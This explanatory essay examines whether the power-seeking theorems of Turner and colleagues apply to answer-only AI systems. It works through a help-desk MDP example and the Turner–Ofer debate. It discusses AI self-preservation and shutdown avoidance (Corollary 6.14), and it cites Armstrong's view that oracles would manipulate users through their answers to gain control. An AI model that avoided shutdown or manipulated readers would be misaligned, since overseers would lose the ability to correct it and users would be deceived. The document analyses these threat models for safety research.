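# Do power-seeking theorems apply to AI systems that can only give answers?

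## Giving an answer as taking an action

The power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about agents that pursue their goals as well as possible. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most goals make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open. Many environments in which someone can shut the agent down have these symmetries, and there, staying in operation is optimal for most goals.

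The theorems' implications are less clear for an answer-only agent ("answerer" for short), whose every action is to output a string of text. An answerer cannot move money or run a program. It affects the world beyond its own text only through its readers, who may act on an answer, reply or stop reading. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 deployed AI products, draws a similar distinction about harm. Chatbots often cause harm when a user acts on their output, for instance by running malicious code that a chatbot wrote, while a system with tools can break into a website directly.

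The restriction to answers began as a safety proposal. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined an "Oracle AI", which does nothing in the world except answer questions. They worried that a superintelligent system would have great power to steer the future by goals that might be flawed, a problem for which nobody had found a general solution. Limiting what the system can do looked more tractable than perfecting its goals. After reviewing various methods of control, they concluded that an Oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) expected most Oracles to have a motive to gain control over the world by manipulating users through the content of their answers, and thought that a highly intelligent one might be very good at it. Because this claim is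 about most Oracles, whatever their particular goals, the power-seeking theorems might support or undermine it.

The suspicion behind the power-seeking theorems is older than the theorems themselves. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls it the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that some means serve such a wide range of final goals, in such a wide range of situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's first example is self-preservation. An agent whose goal extends into the future can often do more for that goal if it continues to exist, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it places no value on its own survival. Bostrom compares such reasons to a person's reasons for filing a tax return, which hardly anyone has an urge to do. The agent need not have a reason to preserve any particular running copy of itself, since software that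 can duplicate itself may lose little when one copy stops. The thesis is informal, though, and does not specify whether the "wide range of situations" includes one in which an agent can only write text.

Turner and colleagues put part of this argument in mathematical form, and others have since cited the result for AI systems in general. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of dangers from AI, does so using two examples, a system that manages a company's supply chain and simulated agents that play hide-and-seek with movable blocks. Both act directly on their surroundings. The philosopher David Thorstad objects, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), that Turner and colleagues themselves go beyond their proofs when they conjecture, without extended argument, that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Applying the proofs to a system that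 only gives answers goes further still, because even its situation can be described in more than one way.

### States, actions and rewards

Turner and colleagues state their results for a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential choices. An agent in some state takes an action and arrives in a new state, where it chooses again. A help-desk conversation has this form. Suppose a customer writes that their home internet has failed, and the answerer has two possible replies. It can send a full page of instructions, after which the customer closes the session, or it can ask about the lights on the router. The question keeps the session open, and once the customer replies, the answerer chooses among three further answers: restart the router, change the cable, or call the provider.

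Described this way, the closing-reader example has six states. The customer is waiting for a first reply, the session is open for a second one, the session is closed after the instructions, or the customer has followed one of the three further answers. The closed session and the three outcomes are end states, which the agent never leaves. The transition function specifies what follows each action. In the example every action has one certain result, but a transition function can also hold probabilities. If one customer in ten gives up when asked about the lights, the question leads to an open session with probability 0.9 and to a closed one with probability 0.1. The process is Markov because the next state depends only on the present state and the action.

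A reward function assigns a number to each state and represents what the agent is meant to maximize. A firm that wants short calls would assign a high number to the closed session, and a firm that wants working connections would assign it to any outcome that gets the customer online. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) assigns the reward to a state together with the action taken in it, whereas Turner and colleagues assign it to the state alone. This difference matters for an answerer because a reward on actions can favour a particular wording directly, while a reward on states can do so only if the state records the wording.

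A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and it is optimal for a given reward function if no other policy does better. Which policy is optimal also depends on the discount rate γ, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later reward counts. The agent adds up the reward of the next state, plus γ times the reward of the state after that, plus γ² times the next, and so on. At γ = 0 only the next state matters, and when γ is near 1 the distant future matters most. Suppose the closed session has a reward of 0.6, a restarted router has a reward of 1 and every other state has a reward of 0. An end state gives its reward again at every step, so sending the instructions yields 0.6 + 0.6γ + 0.6γ² and so on, which comes to 0.6/(1 − γ). Asking about the lights and then recommending a restart yields 0 at the first step and 1 at every later one before discounting, for a total of γ/(1 −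 γ). Sending the instructions is therefore better when γ is below 0.6, and asking first is better when γ is above 0.6. For example, the totals are 1.2 for the instructions and 1 for the question at γ = 0.5, but 6 and 9 at γ = 0.9.

Kaufmann and colleagues write the model as (S, A, P, R, d₀, γ), where these stand for the states, the actions, the transition function, the reward function, the probabilities of the starting states, and the discount rate. Turner and colleagues take the reward function out of the model, keep the states, actions and transitions fixed, and ask which actions are optimal as the reward function varies. The list of states therefore determines both what can happen and which goals are counted in the theorems' claims about most goals.

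### Transcript states and world states

One natural choice of state for an answerer is a transcript state, which contains only the text so far. It starts with the customer's complaint and grows with each message from either side. The alternative is a world state, which includes the readers and what they do, for example whether the customer is still at the screen or whether the router now works.

The two descriptions differ once the customer leaves. In the world-state version, which is the one used so far, the closed session is an end state because no further string reaches anybody. A transcript doesn't record that the customer has left, so if the answerer outputs another string after the instructions, the text grows by that string whether or not anyone reads it. On a strict reading, the same three further answers are therefore available after either first reply, which gives six possible final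 transcripts, three after the instructions and three after the question. The world-state version has only one end state after the instructions and three after the question.

Transcript states and world states also allow different goals. A reward function on transcripts can depend on anything in the text, such as whether the advice is polite, whether it mentions the cable, or whether the customer typed "thanks, that fixed it", but it cannot depend on whether the router works. Suppose two conversations have the same text, but one customer typed those words because the connection was back and the other typed them to get away. Both conversations end in the same transcript state, so they must receive the same reward. A reward function on world states can assign them different rewards. However, it may have to assign the same reward to two wordings of the same advice, if both lead the customer to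 do the same thing and the world state doesn't record the text. If the world state includes the chat log, the reward function can depend on both the text and the router.

In *MDPs are not subjective*, a post about the theorems, Turner disputes that a modeller can get any result by picking the right description. On Turner's account, the MDP follows from how the designer encodes states and actions and from the part of the world that the agent is connected to. For example, someone might propose that death by the red ghost in the video game Pac-Man is five googolplex different end states that look alike, in which case most reward functions would favour dying at once. Turner replies that this is a factual claim about the encoding, and that it is false because one cannot write reward functions that treat all those deaths differently.

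By that test, a help-desk system whose only input is the chat log seems to have transcripts as its states. But the people who deploy it care about routers and customers, and the main views on answer-only systems differ on whether the states should be described as transcripts or as situations in the world that include those routers and customers.

Using world states also raises a technical problem. In an MDP the agent observes its current state, but an answerer only receives text, from which it can at best infer whether the router works. Strictly speaking, the world-state description of an answerer is therefore a partially observable MDP, in which the agent has only evidence about its current state. Turner and colleagues prove their theorems for fully observable MDPs. Turner suggests in a footnote to the post that the point about encodings carries over to partially observable MDPs, but that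 point is much weaker than the theorems.

### How training already models an answer

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, already treat text generation as a decision problem of this sort. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) compares the two usual versions. In the token-level model, an action is the choice of the next token, a word or piece of a word, from a fixed vocabulary. The state is all the tokens so far, including the user's prompt, and the transition appends the new token. A special token that marks the end of the response leads to an end state, after which there is no more reward. In the whole-response model, the system sees the prompt and chooses the complete response as a single action. Specialists call this a contextual bandit.

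*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) takes its token-level MDP, including a maximum length at which generation stops, from 2023 work by Ramamurthy and colleagues. Kaufmann and colleagues also cover both the token-level and bandit versions, and they find the bandit version appealing for its simplicity, since the learner has no transitions to explore.

In practice, training often mixes treating a response as one action with treating each token as an action. In the classical method of reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare responses, developers fit a reward function to their judgements, and the model then learns to score well on it. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the fitted reward function scores the response as a whole, as in a bandit, while the optimization runs token by token. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*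 (2026) describes one arrangement in which every token earns zero except the last, which earns the score for the complete response. There is no discounting, so the final score counts in full at every token. But reward stops at the end of the response, so an optimal policy in this model looks ahead only to the end of its own text.

For a single response, both versions describe the answerer by transcripts, so the state doesn't record whether a reader tried the advice. The choice in the closing-reader example between ending the session and keeping it open also disappears, because the instructions and the question are just two responses with two scores. That choice returns in conversations of several turns. *SeeUPO* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training agents over many turns, notes that token-level transitions are certain within one turn but become uncertain once outside feedback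 enters the text. In the version where each turn is one action, Hu and colleagues let the state represent the environment itself, with real transitions from turn to turn. This makes a one-turn task a bandit and a multi-turn task a standard MDP. They test their method on tasks in which the agent operates software, so the environment is a set of computer programs. In a help-desk conversation, the environment would be the customer and the router, so its state would be a world state.

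Many deployed models can now use tools as well. *How are AI Agents used?* (2026), an analysis of 177,436 agent tools by the UK AI Security Institute, reports that language-model agents can send emails, browse the web, run code and make payments, often with minimal human oversight. The answer-only agent is therefore a special case. Since a request to a tool is also a string of text, the main difference is that a person has to read the answer-only agent's output before it has any effect.

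## What the power-seeking theorems prove

The closing-reader example is small enough that each theorem can be checked by hand. Here "bye" means sending the instructions and "more" means asking about the lights. From the starting state s, "bye" leads to the closed session, c, and "more" leads to the open session, m. From m, each of three further answers leads to a different end state: a restarted router (w1), a changed cable (w2) or a call to the provider (w3). As before, all of these are world states, and every answer has one certain result.

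### Visit distributions and POWER

Turner and colleagues describe an agent's options at a state by the futures it can produce from there. Each policy has a visit distribution, which lists how much discounted time the agent spends in each state, with the current time step counting as 1. If the answerer sends "bye", it spends 1 in s and γ + γ² + γ³ + …, or γ/(1 − γ), in c. If it sends "more" and then recommends a restart, it spends 1 in s, γ in m and γ²/(1 − γ) in w1. The other two answers it can give after "more" lead to the same amounts, with w2 or w3 in place of w1. So s has four visit distributions, while c has only one, because the answerer's output there doesn't affect what happens.

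The value of a policy is the sum of these weights, each multiplied by the reward of its state. (The earlier totals for the router began at the next state instead of the current one, which doesn't change how the policies rank.) An optimal policy has the visit distribution with the highest sum. The visit distributions depend only on the environment, not on the reward function. Turner and colleagues set aside futures that are never uniquely best. For example, an agent that can stay in either of two neighbouring states never does strictly better by alternating between them than by staying in the one with the higher reward.

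Their measure of power follows a common philosophical definition, on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. An agent's optimal value at a state measures how well it can achieve one goal from there, so the average of this value over many reward functions measures how well it can achieve goals in general. For a state x, the formula is

POWER(x, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(x, γ) − R(x)]

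Here V\*(x, γ) is the highest value that any policy achieves from x, R(x) is the reward of x, and E is the average over reward functions drawn from a chosen distribution. The formula subtracts R(x) because the agent is already in x and cannot control that reward. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. At c the answerer collects R(c) forever, so V\* is R(c)/(1 − γ). Subtracting R(c) leaves γR(c)/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives R(c). Its average is 1/2, so the POWER of c is 1/2. At m the same steps give the highest of the three rewards at w1, w2 and w3. The highest of n such numbers is n/(n + 1) on average, so the POWER of m is 3/4. Both results hold at every discount rate between 0 and 1.

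An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER, so "more" seeks more POWER than "bye". This definition compares only the available actions, so an action can seek more POWER than another even if it lowers the agent's own POWER. At s, when γ is close to 1, the answerer's POWER is close to 4/5 because it can choose the best of all four end states. Its POWER falls to 3/4 if it sends "more" and to 1/2 if it sends "bye".

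The difference in POWER between c and m also depends on the customer being unable to reopen a closed session. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. If the customer could reopen the session in one step, the POWER of c and m would differ by at most 0.01 at γ = 0.99.

POWER measures only what the agent itself can achieve. Turner and colleagues note that they do not yet formally understand whether, or when, agents that seek POWER tend to take power from others. In the example, the answerer does not harm the customer by asking about the lights.

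### How often an action is optimal

POWER compares the states that actions lead to, but it doesn't settle which action an optimal agent takes. For that, Turner and colleagues define the optimality probability of an action, which is the probability that some optimal policy takes it when the reward function is drawn from a given distribution. The simplest case to calculate is an average-optimal answerer, which maximizes its long-run average reward. The single visit to m then counts for nothing, and only the end state matters. With independent uniform rewards, each of the four end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them lie behind "more". So "more" is average-optimal with probability 3/4 and "bye" with probability 1/4. (With discounting, "more" has a smaller advantage.)

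An action can lead to a state with more POWER and still be less likely to be optimal, so it isn't true by definition that optimal agents seek POWER. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the first is optimal with probability 1/3. Numbers like these arise when the state with more POWER is a detour. Suppose one answer leads to a state x, where the answerer can keep the customer waiting indefinitely or move on to a state y, and y leads to either of two end states. Another answer leads directly to y. For γ close to 1, x has more POWER than y because it gives the answerer three states where it can stay instead of two. But going to x first is optimal only if x has the highest reward of the three, which happens one time in three. Otherwise the direct route is better, since it reaches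 the best end state one step sooner.

Both measures also depend on the distribution of reward functions. If c is the only state that ever has a positive reward, then c has more POWER than m and "bye" is always optimal. A sceptic could object that choosing the uniform distribution assumes the conclusion, because it makes a closed session and a restarted router equally likely to be the answerer's goal. An earlier version of the theorems did assume that rewards were independent and identically distributed across states. The later version uses orbits instead.

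### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

The orbit of a reward function contains every reward function that results from shuffling which state gets which reward. The example has six states, so a reward function with six different values has an orbit of 720 reward functions. In 180 of these, the highest of the four end-state rewards is at c, and "bye" is average-optimal. In the other 540, the highest is at w1, w2 or w3, and "more" is average-optimal. These counts are the same for any six different values. A distribution over reward functions also has an orbit, which contains every distribution that results from shuffling the states in the same way.

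Turner and colleagues say that an action is optimal for most reward functions if, in every orbit, the number of members for which it has a higher optimality probability than a second action is at least as large as the number for which the second action has the higher probability.

The reward function that assigns 1 to c and 0 to every other state has an orbit of six members, one for each state that can be assigned the 1. "More" is the only average-optimal answer when the reward is at w1, w2 or w3, and "bye" is the only one when it is at c. If the reward is at s or m, which the answerer soon leaves, every policy has a long-run average of 0, so both answers are optimal and the case counts for neither. The count is therefore three to one in favor of "more".

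This definition is weaker than the ordinary meaning of "most", since an orbit that splits evenly also meets it. Each main theorem therefore has a second part, which gives a further condition under which the reverse claim is false, so that at least one orbit has a strict majority for the wider set of options. The definition is also stronger than a statement about one distribution. It covers every orbit, so a designer cannot choose a set of reward values for which most ways of assigning them to states favour the narrower option.

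### The relabelling argument

The proof turns each reward function that favours the narrow option into one that favours the wide option. If c has the highest reward of the four end states, "bye" is average-optimal. Exchanging the rewards of c and w1 puts the highest reward at w1, which the answerer can reach only through "more". Exchanging c's reward with that of w2 or w3 has the same effect.

| Reward function | c | w1 | w2 | w3 | Average-optimal first answer |
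|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | bye |
| Exchange c and w1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | more |
| Exchange c and w2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.4 | more |
| Exchange c and w3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | more |

Exchanging c and w1 is enough to prove the claim about most reward functions. The exchange turns each member of the orbit that favours "bye" into one that favours "more", and it never turns two different reward functions into the same one. At least as many members must therefore favour "more" as favour "bye". The exchange doesn't turn every member that favours "more" into one that favours "bye", because if w2 has the highest reward, it still does after the exchange, and "more" remains optimal.

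The general proof compares a narrow set of futures, A, with a wide set, B, that contains a relabelled copy of A. The relabelling must consist of swaps between pairs of states, so that applying it twice restores the original. Suppose that under some distribution of reward functions A is more likely than B to contain an optimal future, and relabel the rewards. B is now at least as likely to contain an optimal future as A was before, because B includes the copy of A. By the same reasoning in reverse, A is now at most as likely to contain one as B was before. B is therefore now more likely than A to contain an optimal future. Since every distribution that favours A has a partner that favours B, at least as many distributions in the orbit favour B as favour A.

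This argument doesn't depend on what the states are. It requires only a relabelling that maps the narrow option's futures into the wide option's futures without disturbing the other futures that compete with them. The theorems differ in how much of each future the relabelling has to match.

### Proposition 6.9: copying whole futures

Proposition 6.9 applies at every discount rate from 0 to 1. It compares two actions at a state. If the visit distributions available after the first action contain a relabelled copy of those available after the second, the first action tends to seek more POWER and tends to be optimal, in the sense of "most" just defined. The claim about POWER also requires that the agent cannot return to its current state after taking the second action. The claim about optimality also requires that the agent cannot reach the states beyond the two actions by taking some other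 action.

The closing-reader example meets both side conditions but fails the main condition. At γ = 0.9, the visit distribution for "bye" puts weight 1 on s and 9 on c. Each visit distribution for "more" puts weight 1 on s, 0.9 on m and 8.1 on one of w1, w2 and w3. Relabelling moves weights between states but cannot split a weight of 9 into 0.9 and 8.1, so no relabelling turns the visit distribution for "bye" into one for "more".

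Adding one time step to the example is enough to make Proposition 6.9 apply. Suppose the customer spends a time step reading the instructions, in state r, before closing the session. The weights after "bye" are now 1 on s, 0.9 on r and 8.1 on c. Exchanging r with m and c with w1 turns this future into the one that ends with a restarted router. The proposition then applies, so "more" is optimal for most reward functions at every discount rate, although at γ = 0 the comparison is only between r and m, and neither is favored.

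Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the symmetries this proposition needs are hard to satisfy. They suggest that it applies to a robot in a room with a vase, where immediately breaking the vase would strictly reduce the robot's options. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an environment that doesn't meet them may still have the tendency. In the original example, the proposition doesn't apply, but direct calculation shows that m has more POWER than c at every discount rate.

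### Theorem 6.13: copying only the long run

Theorem 6.13 requires much less symmetry, but it covers only agents that maximize long-run average reward. It replaces the visit distribution with what Turner and colleagues call a recurrent state distribution, the share of time that the agent spends in each state over the long run. An answerer that says "bye" spends all of that time in c, and one that says "more" spends all of it in w1, in w2 or in w3, depending on the further answer. The states s and m have a share of zero because the answerer visits each only once, so the extra step that blocked Proposition 6.9 no longer matters.

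The theorem compares two sets of long-run distributions, a wide set D and a narrow set D′. It requires that D contain a relabelled copy of D′, and that the distributions in D and D′ share no state with any other long-run distribution the agent could choose, except those that are never uniquely best. If both conditions hold, then for most reward functions D is at least as likely as D′ to contain an average-optimal outcome. If D also contains a distribution that is outside the copy and uniquely best for some reward function, then the same claim with D and D′ swapped is false.

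In the example, D′ contains only c, and D contains w1, w2 and w3. Exchanging c and w1 gives the required copy. The two sets together cover every long-run outcome, so no outcome outside them can overlap with them. The reverse claim fails because w2 and w3 are left over. The theorem therefore applies, and average-optimal answerers tend to end up in one of the three outcomes that follow "more".

Strictly, this result covers only where the agent ends up. It extends to the first action when each option leads to its own separate set of long-run outcomes, which Turner and colleagues call a fork in the road. The example meets this condition because "bye" leads only to c and "more" never does, so "more" tends to be the average-optimal first answer. Proposition 6.12 shows that "more" also tends to seek more POWER at γ = 1. Because POWER changes continuously with γ, an action that strictly seeks more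 POWER at γ = 1 under a given distribution still does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave to later work whether the same is true of the probability of being optimal.

### Why the sets must be disjoint

Informal summaries of the theorem often leave out the condition about shared states. *From single choice to successive choices*, a post that extends the results to several choices in a row, summarizes them as showing that if more "options" are available after one action than after another, then most of the orbit has optimal policies that take the first action. A commenter, Ofer, objected that the theorems require a relabelling with specific properties, not just more options. Ofer added that the summary is false without the "disjoint requirement", and gave an example in which one action leads to more options but most optimal policies take the other.

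For example, suppose that one action lets the agent choose between two end states. Another action leads to a state a, from which the agent can step to b1, b2 or b3 but must return to a each time. The agent has three possible long-run patterns after the second action and only two after the first. But in all three patterns the agent spends half its time in a, so a low reward there reduces the average reward of all three. With independent uniform rewards, the action with only two options is average-optimal about 58% of the time.

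In that case no relabelling makes a copy, because relabelling cannot turn staying in one state into alternating between states. Even where a copy exists, a shared state can make the relabelling argument fail. Suppose that "bye" still leads to c, but "more" leads to a state w where the answerer can stay, or from which it can step to a state v and must then return. In the long run it can stay in c, stay in w, or alternate between w and v. Staying in w looks like a relabelled copy of staying in c. With rewards of 0.6 for c, 0 for w and 1 for v, staying in c is optimal, because alternating averages 0.5. Swapping the rewards of c and w gives w a reward of 0.6, but alternating then averages 0.8, so staying in w is not optimal. With independent uniform rewards, staying in c is average-optimal with probability 5/12, staying in w with probability 4/12 and alternating with probability 3/12. The disjointness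 condition rules out comparing staying in c with staying in w, because alternating also involves w. It allows comparing staying in c with both patterns behind "more" taken together, and one of those two patterns is average-optimal with probability 7/12, against 5/12 for staying in c.

*From single choice to successive choices* shows that overlap between the two branches of a choice has a different effect. Suppose an agent can quit or continue, and if it continues, it can quit again or go on to choose between two further end states. If the two ways of quitting lead to different end states, the theorems give a bound of 3/4 of the orbit for continuing at the first choice and 2/3 for continuing at the second, so half of the orbit continues both times. If both lead to the same "death" state, continuing at the first choice rules out no end state, because an agent for which death is best can still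 reach it by quitting at the second. The share of the orbit that continues both times is then 2/3.

The same thing happens in the closing-reader example if a fourth answer at m also makes the customer close the session. All four end states are then available after "more". When c has the highest reward, "bye" and "more" are both average-optimal first answers, since the average reward doesn't depend on when the session closes, as long as it does. "More" is therefore average-optimal for every reward function, but this no longer means that the answerer keeps the session open, because an average-optimal answerer still ends in c whenever c has the highest reward.

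### Corollary 6.14: avoiding shutdown

Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single state in which an agent can stay forever. If the agent could also stay forever in at least one other state, then for most reward functions the average-optimal outcome is at least as likely to be something other than the first state as to be that state. If there are two or more such other states, the reverse claim is false. The disjointness condition is met automatically, because the corollary compares one long-run outcome with all the others together.

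The main application is shutdown, which models of an agent's task often represent as an end state. An agent that is to end up anywhere else must therefore avoid shutdown altogether. By contrast, average-optimal robots may pass through or pause at a spot in the middle of a room, though they tend not to stay there forever. Turner and colleagues also apply the corollary to Pac-Man without its usual scoring. When a ghost is about to catch the player on the left, going left leads to a single "game over" state, while the other directions keep thousands of long-run outcomes available. For most reward functions it is therefore average-optimal not to go left, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's score.

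For the answerer, the closed session (c) corresponds to shutdown, and the corollary implies that average-optimal answerers tend to avoid it. The corollary applies equally to the restarted router (w1), which average-optimal answerers also tend to avoid because c, w2 and w3 are three alternatives to it. So the result doesn't depend on c representing shutdown. An answerer tends to avoid closing the session because closing is one of several end states in the model and "bye" leads only there.

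### How large the majority is

The original theorems guarantee only that at least half of each orbit agrees, if ties count as agreement. Turner and colleagues asked whether more symmetry would guarantee a larger share. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, proved that it does. If the wide set contains n copies of the narrow set, then in every orbit at least n times as many members favour the wide set as favour the narrow one. The share of the orbit that agrees is at least n/(n + 1), again counting ties as agreement. (The paper also extends the theory beyond optimal policies.)

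The relabellings give n copies only if each one exchanges the narrow set with its own copy and leaves the other copies where they are. The three exchanges in the table meet this requirement. Exchanging c and w1, for example, doesn't affect w2 or w3. The three exchanges also produce three different reward functions, and one can tell which exchange produced each by finding the end state with the highest reward. So each reward function that favours "bye" has three partners of its own that favour "more".

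In an appendix, Turner and Tadepalli apply the result to a small environment from the earlier paper, which has one shutdown state and three other states where the agent can stay. They show that avoiding shutdown is average-optimal for at least three quarters of every orbit, whereas the earlier paper had shown only half. The closing-reader example also has one shutdown state, c, and three alternatives, w1, w2 and w3, so the same bound applies. The bound matches the probability of 3/4 under independent uniform rewards but doesn't depend on that distribution. It can be much higher in larger environments. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one in a million reward functions makes it average-optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

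The bound depends on how many end states represent shutdown. Suppose the router stays the same, but the model now has separate end states for a customer who closes the session satisfied and one who closes it annoyed. Suppose also that the answerer can bring about either by changing the tone of its instructions. There are then two closed end states and still three others. The three others contain only one full copy of the closed pair, so the guaranteed share falls from three quarters to one half. With independent uniform rewards, "more" is still average-optimal with probability 3/5.

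### What the theorems assume

The theorems are valid under their assumptions, but Turner and colleagues caution that they do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. Whether the theorems apply to an answer-only agent depends on whether it meets the following assumptions.

- The environment is an MDP with finitely many states and actions, and the agent observes which state it is in, which an answerer described by world states does not. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to generalize to partially observed environments, but they leave the proof to future work.
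- The agent follows an optimal policy for its reward function. For Theorem 6.13 and Corollary 6.14, optimal means having the highest long-run average reward. Turner and colleagues note that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments.
- Every way of shuffling the rewards counts equally. Designers don't choose reward functions by shuffling, and some members of an orbit may be much more likely to be chosen than others. If a firm wants short calls and deliberately puts the highest reward on c, "bye" is average-optimal for its answerer, even though three quarters of the orbit favours "more".
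- The environment has the required symmetry. Proposition 6.9 needs a relabelled copy of whole futures. Theorem 6.13 needs one only of long-run outcomes, but those outcomes must not share states with the agent's other options. Irregular chance events can prevent an exact copy in either case, and Turner and colleagues leave environments that are only approximately symmetric to later work.

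## The view that an answerer has no general tendency to seek power

Turner, the first author of the theorems, has argued that they imply no tendency to seek power in one natural model of an answer-only agent. In this model the agent can always write another string, and the state records every string it writes. The argument comes from a 2021 exchange with a commenter, Ofer, who described a chatbot salesperson whose state is all the text that it and the customer have written so far. Ofer asked whether this includes messages the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser window, and pointed out that if it does, POWER is the same in every state. Turner agreed and saw no problem for the theory, because no means would serve most goals in such a setting. Ofer disagreed, arguing that a capable chatbot could manipulate the customer.

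### A tree with equal branches

Suppose the answerer chooses from k strings at every step and the state is the list of strings so far. Different sequences of strings always lead to different states, and the answerer can never return to an earlier state because the list only grows. The possible futures therefore form a tree in which every state leads to k new ones, so there are k² possible states after two steps and k³ after three. Whichever string the answerer writes first, the part of the tree that follows has the same shape.

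Since the theorems require a finite number of states, the tree must end, say after T strings, and each complete list is then an end state. In a finite tree, POWER depends on depth. With independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, a state that can lead to n end states has POWER n/(n + 1), and every further string divides n by k. But the answerer never chooses between states at different depths. All the strings it can write at any point lead to states with equal POWER, so it cannot seek POWER by choosing one string over another. In an endless tree, the case Ofer had in mind, POWER is equal everywhere.

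Because the branches are equal, all first strings are also optimal equally often. For any two first strings, a and b, we can swap the reward of each list that begins with a with the reward of the same list beginning with b. This turns each reward function that favours a into one that favours b, and vice versa. In the original closing-reader example, "more" had end states left over after the swap, which gave it a majority. Here nothing is left over, so every orbit has exactly as many members that favour a as members that favour b. In Turner and colleagues' terms, each string's futures contain a relabelled copy of the other's, so Proposition 6.9 applies in both directions.

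The customer's messages don't change this result if the text so far determines each reply, because every string still leads to exactly one new state. Random replies can make the branches unequal. Suppose that string a always gets the same reply, that string b gets one of two replies with equal probability, and that the answerer then chooses among three final strings in each case. Both a and b lead to states with POWER 3/4. With independent uniform rewards, a is average-optimal about 54% of the time, so in some orbits a majority favours a. But if a reward function assigns 1 to a single final transcript and 0 to everything else, its orbit favours b by two to one, because six of the nine final transcripts follow b and three follow a. Since the majority differs between orbits, neither string is optimal for most reward functions in the theorems' sense. Turner expected random environments to show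 no interesting tendency of this kind, but did not prove it, since the answer depends on the details of the randomness.

### The closing-reader example with a log

If the state in the closing-reader example includes a log of everything the answerer writes, the example changes in the same way as with transcript states. The answerer can still write any of the three further answers after "bye", although nobody reads them. "Bye" now leads to three end states (u1, u2 and u3), as does "more" (w1, w2 and w3).

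With independent uniform rewards, each of the six end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the probability that "more" is average-optimal falls from 3/4 to 1/2. The POWER of the closed session, c, rises from 1/2 to 3/4, matching that of the open session, m. Swapping c with m and each unread ending with its counterpart now matches whole futures, including the step in between, so the even split holds at every discount rate. The model has nine states, so a reward function with nine different values has an orbit of 362,880 members. "More" is average-optimal for half of them and "bye" for the other half.

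The customer and the router are the same as before. Only the list of states has changed, which changes the goals that the theorems count. A reward function can now assign its highest value to an unread recommendation to change the cable. Few people would give an answerer that goal, but it counts as much in the orbit as the goal of restarting the router.

Suppose instead that we count only reward functions that assign the same reward to u1, u2 and u3, because these endings differ only in text that nobody reads. If that shared reward and the rewards of w1, w2 and w3 are independent and uniform, "more" is again average-optimal with probability 3/4. Turner accepted the general version of this point. Adding a log of the agent's actions to any MDP with the same number of actions in every state can produce a tree with equal branches. If the goals from the original model stay the same, the same actions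 remain optimal for them, and so does any tendency to avoid shutdown remain. The tendency disappears only if the goals can depend in any way on anything in the log. Turner thought the goals people might want to give an agent are much more structured than that, so he still expected instrumental convergence to appear in practice.

A log of this kind also differs from an ordinary record because it keeps recording the agent's choices even after the agent has been destroyed in the world that the model describes. The logged closing-reader example likewise depends on the answerer's unread strings continuing to enter the log after the customer has gone. Ofer compared the log to a security camera in a room with a robot, since the camera's recording is also part of the state. Turner replied that a destroyed robot can no longer affect the recording, so the usual reasons for avoiding destruction still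 apply.

### Why a more detailed world need not matter

Ofer proposed an Earth-like model to address the possible objection that the result depends on leaving the world out of the state. In this model, the state specifies the position of every atom, and the agent's chosen string appears somewhere in the world at each step. The computer that runs the agent is outside this world, so nobody in it can switch the agent off. The world contains people, money and other computers, and the usual arguments for instrumental convergence seem to apply.

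Turner replied that the theorems do not apply if different sequences of strings always lead to different arrangements of atoms. Each arrangement then corresponds to the one sequence that produced it, and adding a string leads from one matching pair to another. The two models are therefore isomorphic, meaning that they differ only in the names of their states. Any reward function on arrangements of atoms can be converted into one on sequences of strings by giving each sequence the reward of its matching arrangement, and the same strings are optimal in both models.

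This argument relabels one whole model as another, whereas the proofs of the theorems relabel the states within one model. If most reward functions in the Earth-like world favoured strings that lead to a takeover, the same strings would have to be optimal for most reward functions in a model where the agent only puts text into numbered slots. Turner regarded that as absurd, because nothing in the second model makes one sequence of text stand out from the others, and considered the argument decisive.

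Replacing the description of a state with a more alarming one doesn't change how many reward functions favour it. Suppose that w1 in the logged example stands for a customer handing over the password to a bank account instead of a restarted router. The model still has six end states, three reachable after each first answer. With independent uniform rewards, the password state is best one time in six, just as often as the state with an unread note about a cable.

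In this model the agent also cannot gain power. The usual argument for instrumental convergence is that resources help with most goals because an agent with more resources can do more. Here the agent can choose from the same k strings at every step, however rich or friendly its readers are. Its choices can lead to different futures, but none of those futures changes its ability to influence what happens next.

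Greater intelligence wouldn't change this, since no agent can do better than an optimal policy. Turner made a similar point by imagining a universe whose two halves cannot interact, with people in one half and a highly capable AI in the other. Even if the AI's goals are bad, it has no reason to seek power over the people because they cannot help or hinder it, at least if it cares only about what its actions cause.

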